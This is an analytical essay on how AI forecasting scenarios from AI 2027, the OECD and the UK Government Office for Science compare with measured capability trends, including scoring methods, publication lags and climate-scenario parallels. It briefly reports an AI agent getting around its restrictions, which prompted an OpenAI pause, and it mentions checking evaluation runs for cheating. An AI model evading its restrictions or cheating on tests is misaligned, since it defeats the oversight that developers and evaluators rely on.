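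Outside checks are less thorough. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), a forum post from the autumn after publication, found that every prediction for August 2025 had "essentially" come true by the end of September. A one-month delay over four or five months means that events moved at about 80% of the predicted pace. The post was more generous than the scenario's authors, who could cite their missed prediction of 85% on SWE-bench Verified for mid-2025, since the best score at the end of the year was 81%.

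FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company, looked back at AI 2027 after six months and argued for a slower timeline. It had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected. Lifland and Jurkovic list FutureSearch as a co-author of the original timelines forecast, so it isn't fully independent. Its own slower forecast also gives it a stake in the result, opposite to Kokotajlo's. A grader who had no forecast of their own, worked from the original text and published every judgement would be more persuasive than any of these.

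### The acceleration estimate of November 2026

Three months after the August grade, one new estimate put events ahead of the scenario. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They concluded that the company's AI, as measured by well-specified tests, was improving roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mainly because of AI itself.

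Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, worked out what this means for AI 2027. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, so AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. According to the team, this puts reality five months ahead of the scenario. The world took 19 months from publication to reach a point that AI 2027 reaches after 24, so events have moved at about 126% of the scenario's pace.

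The estimate has a wide margin. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3. If AI's share is 80% across that range, its contribution could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.4. Outsiders can't narrow this down, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to say exactly how much. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic who thinks the report "is missing too much".

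AI's contribution to research went from one of the scenario's weakest metrics in August to five months ahead in November, but the real contribution can hardly have changed that much in three months. The two figures measure slightly different things, one software research and the other all of AI progress, but most of the jump is probably because the earlier estimate was too low, the later one is too high, or both.

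Naam's evidence suggests slower improvement, but it comes mostly from real work inside OpenAI and Google. Naam uses little from Anthropic because Anthropic has published less detail, whereas METR studied only Anthropic. Neither source refutes the other, because performance on tests with clear answers could be improving very quickly at Anthropic while performance on messy work improves slowly at OpenAI and Google. AI 2027 describes the single leading company, so the Anthropic figure is more relevant to it if Anthropic leads. But the scenario also concerns actual research, and Naam's kind of evidence is better for judging that.

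The AI Futures Project's members now all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody slows down. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of this update but puts the chance below 50%. He adds that much of the evidence had been available for months, so some people now changing their forecasts are reacting late.

### Scoring probability forecasts

The November estimate also tested the team's model as a probability forecast. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that even with Kokotajlo's settings, the fastest of the three, the model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November 2026.

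A common way to score such a forecast is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the event happened, a forecast of 4% scores 0.96² = 0.92, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25. Here nobody can be sure that it happened. If METR's evidence puts the probability at 50%, the expected score for the 4% forecast is 0.46, still much worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast. A single bad score proves little, because even a perfect forecaster who gives 25 events a 4% chance will see one happen on average, and people tend to notice the surprising one. Still, the team took this one as a sign that something in the model was wrong and started looking for the cause.

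Forecasts of dates need a different rule that rewards narrow ranges and penalises misses. For an 80% interval, the usual interval score is the width plus ten times the distance by which the outcome falls outside, and lower scores are better. In August, Lifland and colleagues gave 80% intervals for the arrival of the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070. If the milestone arrives in 2029, both intervals contain it, but Kokotajlo scores 3.25 and Lifland about 43. Lifland scores better only if it arrives after about April 2034. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so a long pause would make them unscorable.

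*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares different groups' forecasts with 18 months of events. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd's rule of thumb is that what they expect in six months takes six to 18. That is 33% to 100% of the pace they expect, the same measure used for AI 2027. Todd says he underestimated progress too. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, but the capabilities he projected at the time for the end of 2026 turned out too modest.

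The title of Todd's article slightly overstates the pattern. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey in which the group AI Digest asked people to forecast AI progress over 2025. The AI Futures Project reports that respondents expected a top score of 88% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, when the actual best was 81%, but underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. A panel's record on benchmarks therefore may not hold for its economic forecasts, or the reverse.

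Nobody can score LEAP's panellists on the scenarios themselves until the panel looks back on 2030, and even then a good score will show that a forecaster understood the panel. Time-horizon forecasts are hard to score for another reason, which is that the measure has limits and can change. When Cotra gave a median of 24 hours for the end of 2026, METR's suite could not reliably measure horizons that long. The longer tasks added in November may make her forecast scorable, though on a different measure from the one she had in mind. Forecasters who want a clean score should say in advance how to score their forecasts if the measure changes.

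### Do events stay within the range?

The OECD's four scenarios can be compared with the record one capability at a time. The record to late 2026 is uneven:

| Capability | Record to late 2026 | Position against the OECD's scenarios for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Software tasks in tests | About 12 hours at 50% success in February 2026 | Beyond Progress Stalls (4 hours), short of Progress Slows (2 days) |
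| Research tasks at OpenAI | Roughly 2 to 3 hours at 50% success in October | Short of Progress Stalls |
| Mathematics | A reported proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Human level or above, as in Progress Accelerates |
| Writing | Still poor, in one close observer's view | No sign of a lead over the slower scenarios |
| Robots and handling objects | Neither METR's time horizon nor the ECI tests these | No verdict |

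The mathematics and writing entries come from Zvi's late-November news round-up, *AI #196*. He reports that Claude, working with the mathematician Levent Alpoge, proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. He also reports that Anthropic has since cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In the same issue he calls AI "remarkably bad" at writing. A blogger's judgement of prose is much weaker evidence than a machine-checked proof, but the contrast between mathematics and writing fits the other entries.

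No single OECD scenario matches this record. The four main scenarios assume that abilities keep improving at roughly their present relative rates, which doesn't fit a system that proves great theorems but writes badly. An uneven variant such as Digital-Only AI looks closer, though that could change once researchers measure robots as carefully as software.

The METR and OpenAI entries support different conclusions about Progress Stalls. The OECD based its extrapolation on METR's tests, so the METR entry is the right one to compare with the extrapolated number. But the OECD's narratives describe useful work, so a policy team reading them will have in mind something closer to what OpenAI measured.

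Like Witkin, Naam blames such gaps on automatically marked tests, which leave out much of what makes work difficult. A range test can therefore rule out a slow scenario because of software results, even though the scenario still matches what people see at work.

The OECD's formula also gives values for the years before 2030, which allow a tighter test. Starting from GPT-5's original 137 minutes in October 2025, both Progress Continues and Progress Accelerates reach about 3.4 hours by February 2026. METR's estimate of 12 hours, with an interval that starts at 5.3 hours, was well above the fastest scenario. With the re-measured starting value of 214 minutes, both scenarios reach 5.3 hours, the lower end of METR's interval. So events either exceeded the scenarios' range within four months or barely stayed inside it, depending on the version of the test suite.

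The OECD's scenarios for 2030 range from almost no improvement after 2025, in Progress Stalls, to superintelligence, so no outcome can exceed the range and hardly any can fall below it. Before 2030, evidence can only rule out slow scenarios. If AI can complete four-hour tasks in 2026, it won't be limited to one-hour tasks in 2030, but if it can't complete month-long tasks in 2026, it may still do so by 2030. A reader who checks the scenarios halfway through the period will therefore see only slow ones ruled out, whatever the underlying trend.

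The British scenarios from 2023 are even harder to contradict on capability. Their scores have no unit, and "moderately capable", the phrase used for AI Wild West, could describe the systems of 2024 or those of 2026. AI Disappoints looks the least plausible after a 180-fold rise in the time horizon, but disappointment also depends on what people hoped for. No model in Hong's tests met the standard for an employee, so an investor who expected artificial employees by now could fairly claim that AI Disappoints has come true. On safety, OpenAI's pause after an agent got around its restrictions fits Unpredictable Advanced AI, which has the lowest possible safety score.

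Because every axis has an extreme outcome at each end, the scenarios almost unavoidably cover whatever happens on any single axis. The 2023 work does rule out the 19 combinations of outcomes that the Office removed as inconsistent. If one of them occurred, it would show that the Office's reasoning about how the factors interact was wrong. For the 2026 edition, one such outcome would be very capable AI that few organisations use.

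Lifland's interval for the Automated Coder is also very wide, but the width lowers his score. An issuer that gives no probabilities can add extreme futures without penalty, and each one makes the set look safer. A simple remedy would be for every edition to list a few observations that would fall outside all of its scenarios, with a date and a measure for each. If the issuer can't think of any, no event could contradict the set.

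## How far scenarios lag behind the technology

Some scenarios go out of date because AI develops in ways their writers did not expect, and others are already out of date when they are published. The second problem is easy to measure because it requires only four dates per edition: the baseline, the evidence cut-off, publication and replacement.

| Edition | Baseline | Evidence cut-off | Published | Replaced |
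|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science, first | AI of October 2023 | January 2024 at the latest | April 2025 | June 2026 |
| Government Office for Science, second | AI of February 2026 | Between February and June 2026 | June 2026 | Still current |
| OECD | Late 2024 for the scores, 2025 for the time horizon | October 2025 | February 2026 | Still current |
| AI Futures Model, August update | August 2026 | December 2025 for some input series | August 2026 | New forecasts in November 2026 |

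GO-Science wrote the first British edition quickly for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, and its account of the most advanced systems dates from October of that year. A related paper on the risks of advanced AI, based on the same evidence, came out that month. The scenario report is dated January 2024, but GO-Science gives its publication date as April 2025, by which time the report's account of current AI was 18 months old. GO-Science warned in the text that some aspects of the scenarios "may also soon become dated".

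Growth in the time horizon gives a rough measure of such a delay. If the lag is L months and the horizon doubles every D months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(L/D) during the lag.

| Lag | Months | If D is 7 months | If D is 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| First British edition, baseline to publication | 18 | 2.6 doublings (6 times) | 4.5 doublings (23 times) |
| First British edition, baseline to replacement | 32 | 4.6 doublings (24 times) | 8 doublings (256 times) |
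| OECD's scores, baseline to publication | 14 | 2 doublings (4 times) | 3.5 doublings (11 times) |
| OECD, evidence cut-off to publication | 4 | 0.6 doublings (1.5 times) | 1 doubling (2 times) |
| Second British edition, baseline to publication | 4 | 0.6 doublings (1.5 times) | 1 doubling (2 times) |

The AI Futures Model isn't in this table because its capability level came from the ECI of August 2026, the month of the update. Only some of its other inputs were eight months old.

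Measured growth has been at least as fast as in the seven-month column. The best model's horizon was about 4 minutes in October 2023 and 40 minutes by January 2025, so it had grown at least tenfold by the time the first British edition came out. Between January 2025 and February 2026, roughly the period of the OECD's 14-month lag, it grew 18-fold, from 40 minutes to 12 hours. That's faster than doubling every four months, although some of the increase is due to METR changing its task suite in between.

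### Why doublings don't measure AI as a whole

A doubling of the time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human working time. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were barely more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but above 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily again. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore took much less progress than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

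Most of the growth that the first British edition missed before publication, from 4 minutes to 40 or more, was in the easy range. The OECD's lag began at around 40 minutes, where each doubling takes more progress. So although the OECD's scores were four months less out of date when published than the British baseline had been, they may have missed just as much real improvement.

The conversion also covers only a few kinds of work. METR draws its tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. The doubling times that the OECD collected for other kinds of task range from 2.5 to 20 months. Over the same 14 months, horizons would grow nearly 50 times at the fastest of these rates and only 1.6 times at the slowest.

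Some abilities have no doubling time. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in one of METR's November tests. Developers have improved models' coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which works best when a computer can check the answer and is harder to apply where success is ill-defined. After a year, a scenario's description of AI's judgement may therefore need little revision, while its description of coding is badly out of date.

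The OECD's 14-month lag is about 16 points on the ECI, the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. Since each measure gives a different impression of the lag, it seems best to state it in months and convert it only for readers who rely on a particular measure.

### The 12-hour figure

The second British edition was much more up to date than the first, but it still left out a newer measurement. The Government Office for Science published it on 15 June 2026 and used METR's 12-hour estimate for February to describe the present. On 8 May, 38 days earlier, METR had added a newer model, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, to its public tracker. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives the estimate for that model as at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

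The newer figure would hardly have changed the British scenarios. The increase from 12 hours to 16 is 0.4 of a doubling, or less than two months of progress at the faster rate, and METR's intervals for the two models overlap almost completely. The Office also dated its figure to February, so its sentence was correct.

This case still shows how a document can become outdated while its publisher is preparing it. A reader in June would probably have taken the 12-hour figure as current. The Office could have prevented this with a one-line note about the May measurement. Even METR's tracker had no estimate yet for three recent public models, including GPT-5.5.

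### Where the time goes

The delay has five stages: measurement, drafting, expert review, government clearance and publication. The editions above lost time at different ones.

Measurement takes METR at least one to two weeks. Its staff set up access to the model, tune the software around it on a small set of tasks, and then run the model six times on every task in a larger set. These thousand or so runs should take about a day, but they often need restarting. People then check suspicious runs for cheating. METR evaluated Mythos Preview in March and posted the result in May, five to ten weeks later. Some of that delay may not have been due to measurement, because METR publishes an estimate only once it trusts the estimate and the model is public.

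Ten of the OECD's fourteen months of delay arose before drafting was complete, because it used scores for late 2024. The other four months, between the evidence cut-off and publication, included time for comments from experts and national delegations. Rescoring nine indicators takes expert work, but updating only the fastest-moving ones, such as problem solving, would have removed much of the delay.

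The text of the first British edition is dated only three months after its baseline, but it wasn't published until 15 months later. Clearance and publication probably account for most of this delay, and they are also the easiest stages to shorten without weakening the review. A ministry could clear the narratives once and agree in advance that the authors may replace measurements without asking again. A new time horizon from METR isn't government policy, so officials have little reason to approve each one.

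Expert review can overlap with other work. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, describe how climate researchers designed the emission scenarios for their next generation of climate models. The group first met in June 2023, sent a draft to around 80 advisers late that year and held an open review in May 2024. Modelling teams started work that September. The design paper went through another public review and came out in a journal 19 months after they started. By not waiting for that review, the teams risked having to redo some work if a reviewer found a serious mistake.

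Drafters can also add the numbers last. A story about the labour market in 2030 doesn't depend on the latest benchmark results, so reviewers can read it while METR is still measuring. If one person then updates the baseline and another checks it, the figures could be only a month or two old when the scenario is published.

Some shortcuts would save time but make scenarios too unreliable. GO-Science admits that the first edition may have missed evidence or perspectives because experts developed and reviewed it so quickly. Its public consultation was also smaller and faster than the team would have liked. An issuer could save several weeks by using developers' own results before outsiders have repeated the tests, but it would then depend on companies with an interest in those results. Skipping METR's checks for cheating would also save time, but the resulting figures would be untrustworthy.

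### Systems that outsiders can't test

A scenario published the day after a measurement would still lag behind the technology, because METR's tracker covers only public models. During its 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR learned of three recent models that the company had not released. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, one finished training in July 2026, another between August and September, and the third between September and October. When METR published its findings on 5 November, the first had existed for at least three months.

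If the same gap had existed in June, the second British edition's lag would have been seven months instead of four. At a four-month doubling time, that means growth by a factor of 3.4 instead of 2. This is only an illustration, because the gap varies between companies and over time.

Outsiders can also misjudge the speed of progress. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI building better AI), Zvi points out that someone looking only at the public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress had otherwise stayed the same. The unreleased models made that argument much harder to defend. An issuer who uses only public data may therefore underestimate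 both the current level of capability and how fast it is growing.

Anthropic's redactions make METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) hard to check, as co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts. He argues that the redacted details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

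That's a reasonable argument for hiding research methods, but scenario writers only need to know how far the best in-house system is ahead of the best public one. A single figure in months or ECI points would be enough. Anthropic let METR publish a growth rate that included unreleased models, so it evidently doesn't consider every summary number too sensitive to publish. With such a figure every quarter, scenario writers could correct their baselines.

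### Do scenarios need to track models at all?

The Government Office for Science answers these complaints by describing outcomes in 2030, such as which cognitive tasks people still do better than AI. Its scenarios can therefore remain useful for years after their baseline is out of date.

The argument is sound for broad policy planning. Suppose a department wants to know whether its pension plans would still work if AI could do most of what a remote worker does. The answer doesn't depend on whether today's best model has a horizon of 12 hours or 16. The department needs a clear description of that future and enough time to prepare for it.

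Parts of the first British edition also remain accurate. It expected a few large technology companies to dominate the most advanced AI over the following years, and warned that more general systems would be difficult to evaluate across all their possible uses. The 2026 edition reaches much the same conclusions from entirely new evidence, so a department that based its plans on these two points in 2024 would have had no reason to revise those plans.

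The argument fails for the lowest scenario in the range. In the first edition this was AI Disappoints, where capabilities in 2030 have "improved somewhat since the early 2020s", but more slowly than many people expected. Its replacement, Slow Burn, describes AI that outperforms experts in software engineering and writes nearly all code. The Office still wanted a disappointing future in its set, but had to make the AI in it far more capable.

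The OECD's lowest scenario, Progress Stalls, became outdated faster. It gives a four-hour time horizon for 2030, but AI had passed that on METR's tests by the month the paper came out.

Keeping an overtaken scenario in a set can mislead people about the other scenarios. Planners who see four futures in order may think it sensible to prepare for the middle two, which in the OECD's set are Progress Slows and Progress Continues. If the bottom scenario drops out, Progress Continues becomes the middle of the remaining three, so a team that plans for the middle would prepare for considerably more capable AI.

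Slow Burn may also need revising soon. In this scenario, AI in 2030 completes software tasks that take a person days, and does so faster than an experienced human. METR's estimate of at least 16 hours is already equal to two working days, though only at 50% success, and METR also finds that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Progress in Slow Burn slows only after 2028, so the software abilities it describes for 2030 look too low for a world with two more years of rapid progress. The scenario as a whole isn't out of date, because it also requires reliable assistants, factory robots and some ability to learn on the job.

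### How climate scenarios went out of date

Climate scenarios have had the same problem, although their subject changes much more slowly. Because climate models are expensive to run, researchers agree on a few emission pathways, which many studies reuse. For the IPCC's last major assessment, the process from the first emission data to the final climate model runs lasted from 2015 to 2020. By then, as Van Vuuren and colleagues note, several of the projected years had already passed. Studies of the effects on people and nature started even later. In AI, a five-year delay would cover 15 doublings at the four-month rate.

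The best-known outdated climate pathways are RCP8.5 and its successor SSP5-8.5, in which emissions rise very steeply. Hausfather explains in *An assessment of current policy scenarios over the 21st century* that RCP8.5 was meant as a high case, at the 90th percentile of the scenarios without climate policy. But many researchers treated it as "business as usual". These pathways assume a century dominated by coal, but global coal use has been roughly flat since 2013. Hausfather's review of recent studies puts warming under current policies at about 2.7°C by 2100, compared with 4.7°C in SSP5-8.5.

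Pathways at the low-emissions end also went out of date. SSP1-1.9 limits warming to about 1.5°C through very fast cuts in emissions, which became harder to achieve with each year of delay. Hausfather finds that even ambitious national promises to reach net zero would leave emissions well above this pathway. In AI, progress has so far ruled out only scenarios at the slow end.

An outdated pathway may have been reasonable when researchers wrote it. Hausfather argues that nobody can fully separate the effects of cheaper clean energy and climate policy from assumptions that were too high to begin with. In the mid-2000s, a future of heavy coal use seemed much more plausible than it does now. Likewise, the slow progress in AI Disappoints may have been a fair possibility in 2023, even though it didn't happen.

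Researchers have redesigned the pathways for the next IPCC assessment. Van Vuuren and colleagues consider SSP5-8.5 implausible because of cheaper renewable energy, new climate policies and recent emission trends. They also found that many of the old low pathways no longer fit the trends of the 2020s. The new set has seven scenarios, with expected warming in 2100 of about 1.5°C to almost 3.5°C. The highest is "as high as plausible" but lower than SSP5-8.5. All seven start from 2023 emissions data, whereas the old set used historical data only up to 2015.

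The new design also allows for the delay before the scenarios are used. Modellers had to make the lowest scenario ambitious but realistic up to 2030, so that it would still describe a possible policy future when governments and scientists use it in 2028 to 2030. Issuers of AI scenarios could likewise estimate, before publishing, where AI will be halfway through the edition's expected life, and check whether the lowest scenario would still be plausible then.

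The check is simple for AI. If the second British edition lasts 14 months, as the first did, it would remain in use until August 2027, 18 months after its baseline. Starting from 12 hours, the horizon would by then be about 71 hours if it doubled every seven months and 272 hours if it doubled every four. A lowest scenario of two or three working days in 2030 would fail the check even at the slower rate, unless progress slowed sharply first. An issuer may still include an early plateau, but should say that it begins immediately, not after 2028.

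### Updated numbers, expiry dates and warning signs

The easiest remedy is to keep the narrative and update its numbers more often. The OECD could define Progress Stalls as a plateau at the level of the latest update, and replace the four-hour figure whenever METR publishes a reliable new value, so that readers always have a current lower limit. The description of the plateau, with unreliable systems that depend on human help, could stay much the same for a while.

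Climate researchers already accept, vet and release scenarios continuously through a "live" collection called the Scenario Compass (Scheifinger, Riahi and colleagues, 2026, *Key Benchmarks of Global Emissions Scenarios 2025*). Each year they also recalculate benchmarks such as near-term emission cuts and the date of net zero. The recalculation showed that the most ambitious group of scenarios from the last IPCC assessment is now effectively unattainable.

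They also found that the numbers in the collection vary widely, but most of the scenarios still rest on a narrow set of stories about society and the economy. Updating the numbers can make a scenario look current even when its story is out of date. A publisher of AI scenarios who updates the time horizon every quarter should still ask once a year whether the story needs replacing, for instance because companies have begun to slow their own research.

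An expiry date would make users check an edition before relying on it. The issuer decides how much growth since the baseline is acceptable. If the limit is a factor of k and the doubling time is D months, the edition expires D × log₂(k) months after the baseline. A fourfold limit gives 14 months at a seven-month doubling time and eight months at a four-month one. If the count started at publication instead, an edition that took a year to publish would expire a year too late.

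By this rule, the OECD's late-2024 scores reached their limit in February 2026, the month of publication, at the slower rate, or in August 2025 at the faster one. The second British edition would reach its limit in April 2027 at the slower rate, or in October 2026 at the faster one. These dates apply to the software part of the baseline. Conclusions about who controls advanced AI could reasonably stay valid for longer, so a single date for a whole report would be too crude.

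Publishers can keep an expired scenario available and label it with the uses it still has. Hausfather notes that the IPCC now considers RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5 useful only as high-end, high-risk scenarios. Similarly, AI Disappoints could serve as a record of what experts considered a slow future in 2023, with a note that nobody should test a new policy against it.

Warning indicators are published signs that the world is moving towards one scenario or away from another. They could alert users before an expiry date, but only if someone can observe them in time. Anthropic's experience shows how difficult that is. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold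 by then. METR had access to a private version of Anthropic's report and published its review nearly four months, or about one doubling, after that date.

An exact number leaves less room for argument than a threshold described in words, but only if it falls within the range the test can measure. In May 2026, for example, METR's tests couldn't have shown whether Mythos Preview had passed a warning sign set at 20 hours.

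Indicators outside the laboratories are easier to check. The British narratives contain several events that issuers could use as indicators, such as a fall in AI company valuations in 2028, which anyone could observe from public data. That fall wouldn't show whether Slow Burn or Open Frontier was closer to reality, because it happens in both. A better indicator for that purpose would be the share of businesses outside the US and Europe that build on Chinese AI, which is their usual choice in Open Frontier.
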